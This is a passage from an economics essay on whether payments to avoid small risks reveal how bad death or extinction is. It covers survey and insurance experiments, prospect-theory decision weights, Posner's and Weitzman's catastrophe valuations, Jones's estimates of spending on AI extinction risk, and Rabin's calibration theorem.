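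In the model, $7 million is the sum whose complete loss would be as bad as dying, but the value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, so the two are not comparable. The model's disutility of death in dollar units is still about 160 trillion, because the curve is so steep that the last dollars lost matter enormously more than the first. The person would pay about $3 million of their $7 million to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, whereas an ordinary value of a statistical life of $7 million implies a payment of $70. Risk aversion therefore explains the refusal, but it also implies behaviour towards everyday risks that hardly anyone shows.

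Blasco and Chichilnisky test their functions on a coin toss that pays $100 or $200. Under the exponential function, the toss is worth almost exactly $150, which seems reasonable. They reject another function, u(x) = −x^(−7), because it gives only $110.30. But that calculation treats the prize as everything the person has. If we add the millions that represent the person's life, as in the pill calculation, the second function also gives $150 to within a cent. We therefore can't use a small coin toss to determine which of these functions is right, or whether either is.

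### Twice the risk reduction

Surveys of what people would pay for safety offer a more direct test, because researchers can vary the size of the risk reduction. Expected utility theory implies that payments for small reductions should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) reports that in many surveys, payments rise much less than proportionally or don't measurably rise at all. It cites a review of 405 studies, fewer than 20% of which showed even a weak response to the size of the reduction.

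Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, looked more closely at whose payments fail to follow the probability. In 2012, 1,000 French adults answered an online survey about a food that cost more but contained safer pesticides. The ordinary food carried a yearly risk of fatal illness of 3 or 4 in 10,000, and the safer one reduced this by 1 or 2 in 10,000. Respondents saw the risks as coloured areas on the screen. They were then asked whether they would buy the safer food at an extra cost of between €10 and €6,000 a year, and asked again at double that amount if they accepted or half if they refused.

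Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo derived four tests from expected utility theory. Payments should be nearly proportional to the risk reduction, should hardly depend on the starting risk, shouldn't fall as income rises, and shouldn't exceed income. When they analysed all the answers, doubling the risk reduction multiplied payments by only 1.35. When they left out later questions about individual members of the household, which may have tired people, the factor rose to 1.6. The data were too noisy to distinguish 1.6 from a doubling, so these answers passed the first test.

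Respondents differed widely around these averages. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that answers come from a few types of respondent and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. One type, with 29% of responses, would pay only about 9% more for twice the reduction, which was not distinguishable from zero. Another 29% responded strongly to the size of the reduction, but their answers implied that they would pay more than €200,000 to reduce a risk by 1 in 10,000. The remaining 42% passed all four tests. For them, doubling the reduction multiplied payments by about 1.7, and the implied value of a statistical life was about €2 million for the respondent's own risk.

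Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo suggest using the estimates from this 42% for the whole population. One might object that they select the answers that agree with the theory and then use the theory to interpret them. Even these respondents failed a further test, since they would pay no more to protect their whole household than to protect themselves alone.

They also propose a useful check on the basic inference, which is to divide the *extra* payment for the larger risk reduction by the extra reduction, rather than one payment by one reduction. If a person pays $5 for either reduction, the inferred value is then zero instead of large. In the analysis of all the answers, this lowered the median value of a life from €4.9 million to €2.2 million.

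When payments respond only weakly to probability, the disutility inferred from them can be much larger for tiny risks. If payments rise by a factor of 1.35 each time the risk doubles, then each tenfold fall in the risk multiplies the implied disutility by about 3.7. If that pattern continued far enough, a life valued at €5 million at a risk of 1 in 10,000 would appear to be worth about €3.3 billion at one in a billion, even though the person's attitude to death had not changed.

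### Bids that split into two groups

It is hard to say how wrong the values inferred from these surveys are, because nobody knows how bad death is for each respondent. Experiments on insurance against small monetary losses avoid this problem, because losing $40 is about 40 times as bad as losing $1 for almost anyone. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bids were close to the expected loss except at a probability of 0.01, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

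The split also appeared in a second experiment, with a 0.01 probability of losing $40, and McClelland and colleagues found that the split persisted over 50 rounds. The expected loss was 40 cents. Suppose half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids 80 cents. The average bid then equals the expected loss, although nobody bids close to that amount. If we divide each bid by 0.01, we value the $40 loss at $0 for half the group and $80 for the other half. We know both figures are wrong only because the loss is in dollars.

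*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar pattern with larger stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more.

Several explanations have been offered for why some people pay nothing. In the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, perhaps because they ignore any probability below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer an explanation consistent with expected utility theory, based on the effort it takes to find out how likely a rare disaster is. If that time and trouble are worth $20 to a homeowner,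 and the right insurance would make them only $10 better off, they are sensible not to look into it. Their refusal then shows very little about how bad the disaster would be. But this can't be the whole explanation, since many people pay nothing even when an experimenter tells them the exact probability.

### Decision weights

People who pay too much to avoid an improbable event may be giving small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory allows. In *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, w(p), instead of by its probability p. For small probabilities, w(p) is typically larger than p. The person pays c dollars to remove a small chance p of X if w(p) × D(X), where D(X) is the disutility of X, is at least as large as the disutility of losing c. The lower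 bound on D(X) therefore becomes roughly c/w(p).

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula for the weights in 1998. With a typical value for its one parameter, it is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

At a probability of one in a billion, −ln p is about 20.7. Raising this to the power 0.65 gives 7.17, and exp(−7.17) is about 7.7 × 10^-4. A person with this function responds to a one-in-a-billion chance as if it were about 1 in 1,300. Refusing the pill then implies that death is at least as bad as losing

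€152,450 / (7.7 × 10^-4) ≈ €200 million

if each euro counts as one unit. This is far less than €152 trillion, but still 40 times a value of €5 million. To bring it down to €5 million, we would have to lower the parameter from 0.65 to about 0.41, and the person would then give a 1% chance a weight of about 15%.

The table applies the same formula to a five-dollar payment.

| Probability of X that $5 removes | Decision weight | Least D(X) without decision weights | Least D(X) with decision weights |
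|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.067 | 500 | 74 |
| 10^-4 | 0.014 | 5 × 10^4 | 350 |
| 10^-9 | 7.7 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^9 | 6,500 |
| 10^-100 | 1.3 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^100 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 10^-500 | 4 × 10^-43 | 5 × 10^500 | 10^43 |

In the last row, decision weights reduce the lower bound by a factor of more than 10^457. But no data support the function at such probabilities, and the result is very sensitive to the parameter. Changing the parameter from 0.65 to 0.55 lowers the last figure to about 5 × 10^21, and changing it to 0.75 raises the figure to about 3 × 10^86. At a probability of 1%, parameters of 0.55 and 0.75 give weights of 0.099 and 0.043. An experimenter would have to measure decision weights at ordinary probabilities very precisely to learn anything about the weight at 10^-500, and even then would have to assume that the formula holds there.

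With decision weights, it also matters whether a payment removes a risk or only reduces it. Under expected utility theory, a five-dollar payment implies the same lower bound on disutility for any reduction of 10^-500. With Prelec's function, lowering a 1-in-10,000 risk by 10^-500 changes the decision weight by only about 4 × 10^-499, so the payment implies a disutility of about 10^499 dollar units. If the same payment removes a 10^-500 risk entirely, it implies only 10^43. An observer can't choose between the two figures without knowing how likely the payer initially thought X was.

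The formula doesn't describe everyone, either. It predicts that people will pay about $2.70 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40. This might fit the high bidders, but no function that gives a 1% chance a positive weight can explain the people who bid nothing.

### Imprecise impressions of probability

Prospect theory takes decision weights as a fact about how people choose. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, attribute similar behaviour to imprecise perception. In their model, a person who reads a probability keeps only a noisy impression of it, and makes the best possible bid given that impression and the probabilities they have learned to expect. This pulls estimates towards the middle of the usual range, so people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

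Suppose somebody remembers only that a risk was "tiny", and thinks 1 in a thousand and 1 in a million are equally likely. Their best estimate is the average, about 1 in 2,000. If the true figure was 1 in a million, they will pay about 500 times too much, even though their estimate was reasonable given what they remembered.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 28 students. In each problem, a student saw a chance, from 0.05 to 0.95, of gaining or losing an amount between $5.55 and $22.20. The student moved a slider to show what they would pay for the chance of a gain or to avoid the chance of a loss. One choice, picked at random, counted for real money. Each problem came up eight times, mixed in with the others, so the researchers could see how much a student's answers varied.

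At probabilities of 10% or less, students usually bid more than the expected gain or loss. Their answers to the same question also varied most when the probability was small, as the model predicts. As the amount of money rose, bids fell relative to its expected value, most clearly at low probabilities. An observer who divided the bids by the probability would therefore overestimate how bad both small and large losses are, but underestimate how much worse a large loss is than a small one.

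Other experiments that Khaw and colleagues cite support the view that the pattern has little to do with attitudes to risk. In one, people valued a guaranteed fraction of a sum of money instead of a chance of winning all of it. They made much the same errors, even though nothing was uncertain.

If imprecision is the cause, a payment for protection against a 10^-500 chance may show mainly how a person responds to the idea of an extremely small chance. Few people would have a different impression of 10^-500 than of 10^-100, although they could say which is smaller. The distortion would also be an error that the person might want to correct, whereas someone could defend decision weights as part of their preferences. However, the students never saw a probability below 5%, so the experiment doesn't show what impression people form of even a one-in-a-million chance.

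### Making small probabilities easier to judge

Visual aids can bring people's stated payments closer to proportion with the size of a risk reduction. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, compared three visual aids in a survey about the risk of death. Respondents who saw no visual aid offered about the same amount whatever the size of the risk reduction. Those who saw a linear scale offered more for a larger reduction, but less than proportionally more. Answers were consistent with proportional payments among those who saw an array of 25,000 dots or a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold change takes up the same distance.

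Researchers can also ask about larger probabilities. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues attribute part of the insensitivity in surveys to the difficulty of understanding very small risks, which Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman examined in 2001. They suggest asking about changes of several percentage points, such as a change in the lifetime risk of cancer. This introduces two new biases. Large payments use up a person's income, which reduces what they will pay for each further reduction in risk, and people who are likely to die anyway have less reason to save their money. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues developed a method to correct for both biases. It recovered the right values from simulated answers, but they haven't yet tried it on answers from real people.

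*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) examines the effect of showing people the total probability of a repeated risk over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, and seeing the larger number may persuade more homeowners to insure. In six experiments with real incentives, the effect stayed the same size when people decided repeatedly and saw the results.

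Experience has had mixed effects on people's bids. Fifty rounds of bidding didn't remove the split that McClelland and colleagues observed. In an experiment cited by Khaw and colleagues, however, bids came closer to expected values after people watched several draws from a gamble. But someone watching one draw per second would take about 32 years, on average, to see a one-in-a-billion event.

Most of these methods don't help at 10^-500. Adding up the risk over 30 years raises it only to 3 × 10^-499, and nobody could print enough dots. A logarithmic scale is still possible. At one centimetre per power of ten, it would be five metres long, with the pill nine centimetres from the start. A person could use it to see how much smaller one probability is than another. But to turn that comparison into a payment, they would have to multiply the probability by D(X), so they would already need to know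 the number the observer hopes to infer.

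## Do the prices people put on small risks extend to catastrophes?

Inferring a disutility from a price works best when many people face a risk large enough that the deaths can be counted, and work is the main example. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year and pays $1,420 a year more. Ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use data on thousands of workers to estimate how pay rises with the death rate, after allowing for education, experience, industry and other factors. The estimate is based on people who took the jobs, who may be less cautious than others or may misjudge the danger.

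The $14.2 million value of a statistical life comes from the current version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which sets it for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department has since used a method from 2013 to adjust it for inflation and growth in real incomes, so the 56% increase doesn't reflect any new finding that people fear death more.

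*Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues that the search for one number to use for every risk is misguided, especially if the rate at which people trade other goods for safety varies with the size of the risk change. Anyone who applies the official figure to a catastrophe assumes that this rate stays the same far outside the range where researchers measured it.

### Howard's model

The decision analyst Ronald Howard published a model in 1980 of when payments for safety should be proportional to the risk. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, used it to evaluate Pathfinder, a computer program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. He needed a common scale for minor and grave mistakes, because some wrong diagnoses led to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics and others were often lethal. Patients with Hodgkin's disease, for example, had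 a 90% chance of a cure if they were treated at once, but less than 20% if a doctor mistook it for a viral infection and they came back only when major symptoms appeared.

His scale was the risk of immediate, painless death that a person would accept to avoid an outcome. People can answer this directly for a serious illness. For a minor one, Heckerman asked for a price and converted it. If someone would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, and values small risks of death at a rate of $20 million per life, the treatment is as bad as a risk of

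$100 / $20,000,000 = 5 in a million

In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, first published in 1989, Howard (2009) gave the name *micromort* to what the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to call a micro-risk. In this unit, the antibiotics are as bad as five micromorts.

Inferring a very large utility from a small payment assumes that payments are proportional to risk. In Howard's model, this is true for risks below about 1 in 1,000. Above that, proportionality leads to absurd results. In Heckerman's example, a person wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. If compensation rose in proportion to risk, the same person would agree to be killed for $10 million.

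A simpler calculation than Howard's shows the same pattern for someone with $1 million, the utility function u(w) = −1/w and a disutility of death of 20 million dollar units, assuming that money is no use to them once they are dead.

| Risk of death | Proportional payment | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $1,996 | $2,004 |
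| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $19,608 | $20,429 |
| 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $166,667 | $253,165 |
| 1 in 25 | $800,000 | $444,444 | $5 million |
| 1 in 20 | $1 million | $500,000 | No sum is enough |

Because of diminishing marginal utility, the amount this person would pay to avoid a risk grows more slowly than the risk and is limited by their wealth, while the compensation they would need to accept it grows faster than the risk. No sum of money gives this person a gain of more than 1 million dollar units, so no sum can compensate them for a chance of death above 1 in 21.

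Heckerman tested proportionality by asking the pathologist who had supplied Pathfinder's medical knowledge what he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The answers fitted a constant value of life to within a factor of two, with a median of $20 million. That agrees well enough with the table, where the payment at 1 in 20 is half the proportional one. But the pathologist was one man answering hypothetical questions, none about a risk below 1 in 1,000. Howard's model implies proportional payments down to 10^-500 because it assumes expected utility, and the survey evidence suggests that many people's payments aren't proportional to the risk.

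### Posner's price for extinction

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner used values of this kind to put a price on the end of humanity. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, sets out the calculation for an asteroid ten kilometres across:

6 billion deaths × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

The doubling accounts for people who would never be born. Posner accepted the usual estimates of a few million dollars for a life in a rich country, but he proposed dividing that value by about 100 whenever the probability of death is below one in a million. A life normally valued at $5 million would then be valued at $50,000, so a person would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk but only about five cents to remove a slightly smaller one. Like a threshold for ignoring risks, this cutoff gives different answers for a single year and for a long period, since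 a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million adds up to about 2 in a million over 200 years.

Posner gave three reasons, and Parson finds none persuasive. The first was that studies of risky choices don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that missing data are not evidence for a lower value. Posner also cited research in which people ignored small risks, but people tend to overestimate small risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Finally, Posner argued that if payments stop being proportional to risk when risks are high, they might also do so when risks are very low. Parson answers that consistent utility functions, as in Howard's model, produce the departure at high risks and also make the value of life constant at low ones.

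The adjustment also gives extinction a lower dollar figure than some lesser disasters. Posner considered a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its annual probability is about 1 in 250,000, which is above his threshold, so he used $2 million per life and arrived at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everybody. The magazine Reason reports that he put the cost of a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for extinction.

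Posner mostly used his figures to infer the probability implied by spending on a danger. He divided what the United States spent on the danger each year by the loss it would cause. The country spent about $4 million a year on asteroids. Dividing that by $3 quadrillion, the loss from the smaller asteroid, implies an annual chance of 1 in 750 million, but the estimated chance is about 3,000 times as high. He concluded that the country should spend more, and Parson agrees. But Parson points out that the method ignores what the money can achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the event. The five-dollar inference avoids this mistake only if the observer divides the payment by the reduction in probability that it buys.

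Posner's adjustment could settle the decision about the Brookhaven collider. On his initial figures, the project was worth $400 million more than it cost, before counting the risk of destroying the Earth. Physicists at CERN had put an upper limit on that risk of 1 in 500 million a year. At that limit, the expected loss over ten years, with future losses discounted at 3%, is about $10 million if extinction costs $600 trillion, or $50,000 per life. At $2 million per life, the expected loss is about $400 million, which cancels the project's net benefit. We can't determine which value to use from any observed choice.

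### Weitzman's missing parameter

*Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman, 2007) shows that a value of this kind can matter more than anything else in the analysis. Its main example is climate change. Weitzman used 18 studies to estimate a roughly 2% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. He then asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the distant future.

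The answer depends on how poor the future might be. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. In Weitzman's model, the price of the extra unit is

β × E[C^(−η)]

where β allows for impatience, η measures risk aversion and E stands for the probability-weighted average. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

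This average is finite if the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, because the probability of terrible outcomes then falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises. But we have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely. When the standard deviation is known, a fall of more than ten standard deviations has a probability of about 8 × 10^-24. If we know the mean but estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the probability of a fall of more than ten estimated standard deviations is about 8 × 10^-7. For even larger falls, each further tenfold drop in consumption lowers the probability by an ever smaller factor, while the value of the extra unit still rises a hundredfold. The average is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes this. De Blanc's theorem gave a similar result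 for agents that consider every computable hypothesis, but Weitzman needed only ordinary statistics.

To get a finite price, Weitzman limited how bad the worst outcome could be. His limit depends on the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of losing civilisation or the natural world, a parameter he compared to the value of a statistical life. He could say only that this rate was presumably very big. As it increases, the price of the extra unit increases without limit. In the published version, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) concludes that this kind of uncertainty can easily outweigh the discount rate, which economists had treated as the central issue in climate policy.

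William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the probability of disaster falls slowly enough as severity increases and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of having nothing, and Nordhaus didn't think real societies were like this. His objection resembles jsteinhardt's argument for bounded utility, since both infer a limit from payments people would refuse to make.

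Robert Pindyck also argued for a ceiling on marginal utility. With a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, and a distribution with thin tails can justify as much spending as one with fat tails. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), he had fitted thin-tailed distributions to existing estimates of warming and its economic effects. Unless he assumed extreme values, he generally found that society should give up less than 2% of its consumption to limit warming. These replies avoid an infinite expected loss, but the amount worth spending may still depend heavily on where one puts the ceiling, which we can't infer from wages or smoke detector purchases.

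### Jones on a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, needs no special value for extinction. He uses the ordinary value of a life, about $10 million, and assumes a 1% chance that advanced AI kills everyone in the next decade or so. To avoid a 1% risk of death, each American should be willing to pay

1% × $10 million = $100,000

which is more than a year's GDP per person. A risk of 1% is ten times Howard's limit for proportional payments, so this multiplication gives only a rough idea. Jones therefore builds a model in which the money comes out of each year's consumption. Its utility function has the same shape as the one behind the table above.

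The model also limits how much risk spending can remove. In the main case, no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. Keeping the initial risk at 1% but valuing a life at $5 million gives the same share, because the result depends only on the product of risk and value.

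Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%, values of life between $5 million and $15 million, and a wide range of assumptions about how effective spending would be. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. People's choices about wages and safety can provide evidence for the value of life in this model, but not for how likely the catastrophe is or how much money would help. Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

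### From many deaths to the death of everyone

Suppose each of a million people has a separate 1% chance of dying, so that about 10,000 of them will die. Now suppose instead there is a 1% chance that all million die together. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 and each person's risk of dying is 1%. People who care only about their own survival should therefore pay the same amount to remove either danger.

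In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) accepts this reasoning and applies it to whether to develop an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. With logarithmic utility, people should accept up to a 33% risk of extinction. With greater risk aversion, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. But if the AI would also halve death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

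Someone who rejects a one-in-four chance of extinction on those terms must care about more than their own survival, and wages in dangerous jobs reveal little about such concerns. A miner who dies leaves behind a family, colleagues and a next generation. Part of the miner's extra pay may reflect the family's grief and lost income, and this part would disappear if the family died too. But the miner might care more about their children's survival than their own, or want the things they worked for to continue. Extinction could therefore be less bad or far worse than the same number of separate deaths, even to the people who would die.

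The loss of future generations makes the comparison harder. Posner simply doubled the number of deaths. In one version of his model, Jones counts as many future people as are alive now and gives each of their lives twice the value of an average American's remaining years. This triples the stakes and raises the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk from 15.8% to 29.5%. Both men chose their multipliers themselves, because future people make no payments that anyone could observe. Philosophers disagree even about whether the future is worth having. Mogensen recounts in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Derek Parfit was inclined to think it is but claimed only that our descendants might make the future very good, while David Benatar believes it would be better if there were no more people.

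Adding up private values gives a total in dollars, not a total of disutilities. At the American figure of $14.2 million each, 8 billion lives come to about 10^17 dollars, and at Posner's $50,000 they come to 4 × 10^14. But poor people pay less for safety because they have less money, which doesn't show that death is any less bad for them. The total also isn't the disutility of extinction for any particular person. For someone entirely selfish, extinction might be no worse than their own death.

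One can also count people's concern for each other twice. Suppose Ann would pay at most $100 for a safer car, and her friend Ben would pay $20 for her to have it. Whether the car is worth $100 or $120 depends on why Ben would pay. If he wants whatever makes Ann better off, his $20 should not be added, because having to pay $100 would leave her no better off by her own standards. If he wants her to be safe whether or not she thinks it worth the money, his $20 should be added. An observer who knows only that Ben would pay $20 can't tell which is true.

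Refusals are even harder to interpret when protection benefits everybody. A telescope that finds dangerous asteroids protects people who didn't help pay for it, so each person may refuse to contribute and hope that others will. We can't infer from such a refusal any upper limit on how bad that person thinks extinction would be.

### Rabin's theorem

All these extrapolations assume that one utility function explains both everyday choices and choices about disasters. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that shows how badly this assumption can go wrong. Suppose somebody would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If they maximise expected utility and have diminishing marginal utility, they must also refuse an even bet that risks losing $1,000, however large the possible gain.

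We can see why by dividing the person's possible wealth into blocks of $110. If their wealth is at the boundary between two blocks, they refuse the bet, so the top $100 of the lower block must be worth at least as much to them as the whole upper block. The other $10 of the lower block is worth at least as much per dollar as the top $100, so the lower block is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the upper one.

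If the $110 block just below their present wealth is worth 1, the blocks above it are worth at most 1/1.1, 1/1.1^2, 1/1.1^3 and so on. Their total can't exceed 10, however many blocks they win. Counting down from present wealth, the blocks are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.1^2 and so on, and the first nine, or $990, add up to at least 13.5. At even odds, therefore, no prize can make up for the loss of $1,000.

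The same sum produces numbers like those in the original puzzle without using any tiny probabilities. A person with $1.33 million has about 12,090 blocks of wealth, each worth at least 1.1 times the one above. Losing everything is then more than 5 × 10^500 times as bad as losing one dollar. This person should therefore pay five dollars to remove a 10^-500 chance of bankruptcy, but refusing a small bet is not evidence that anyone has such a preference.

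Refusing the bet has strong implications even if people would not refuse it at every level of wealth. If they would refuse it across a range of only $10,000, a dollar at the bottom of that range must matter nearly 5,000 times as much to them as a dollar at the top.

The main reply is that people judge outcomes as gains and losses from their present situation, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. If losses count double, the $100 loss in the small bet feels like $200 against a gain of $110, so the person refuses the bet however rich they are. They will still risk $1,000 at even odds for any gain above $2,000. We therefore can't infer from their refusal of the small bet what the last dollars of a fortune are worth to them. Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal later proved similar theorems for many alternatives to expected utility theory that assign utilities to final wealth, so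 changing only how a theory weighs probabilities isn't enough to avoid the problem.

This reply explains the refusals, but it doesn't reduce the figure of 5 × 10^500. The five dollars and X are both losses, so doubling the weight of losses doubles both sides of the inequality and leaves the ratio of X to the five dollars unchanged.
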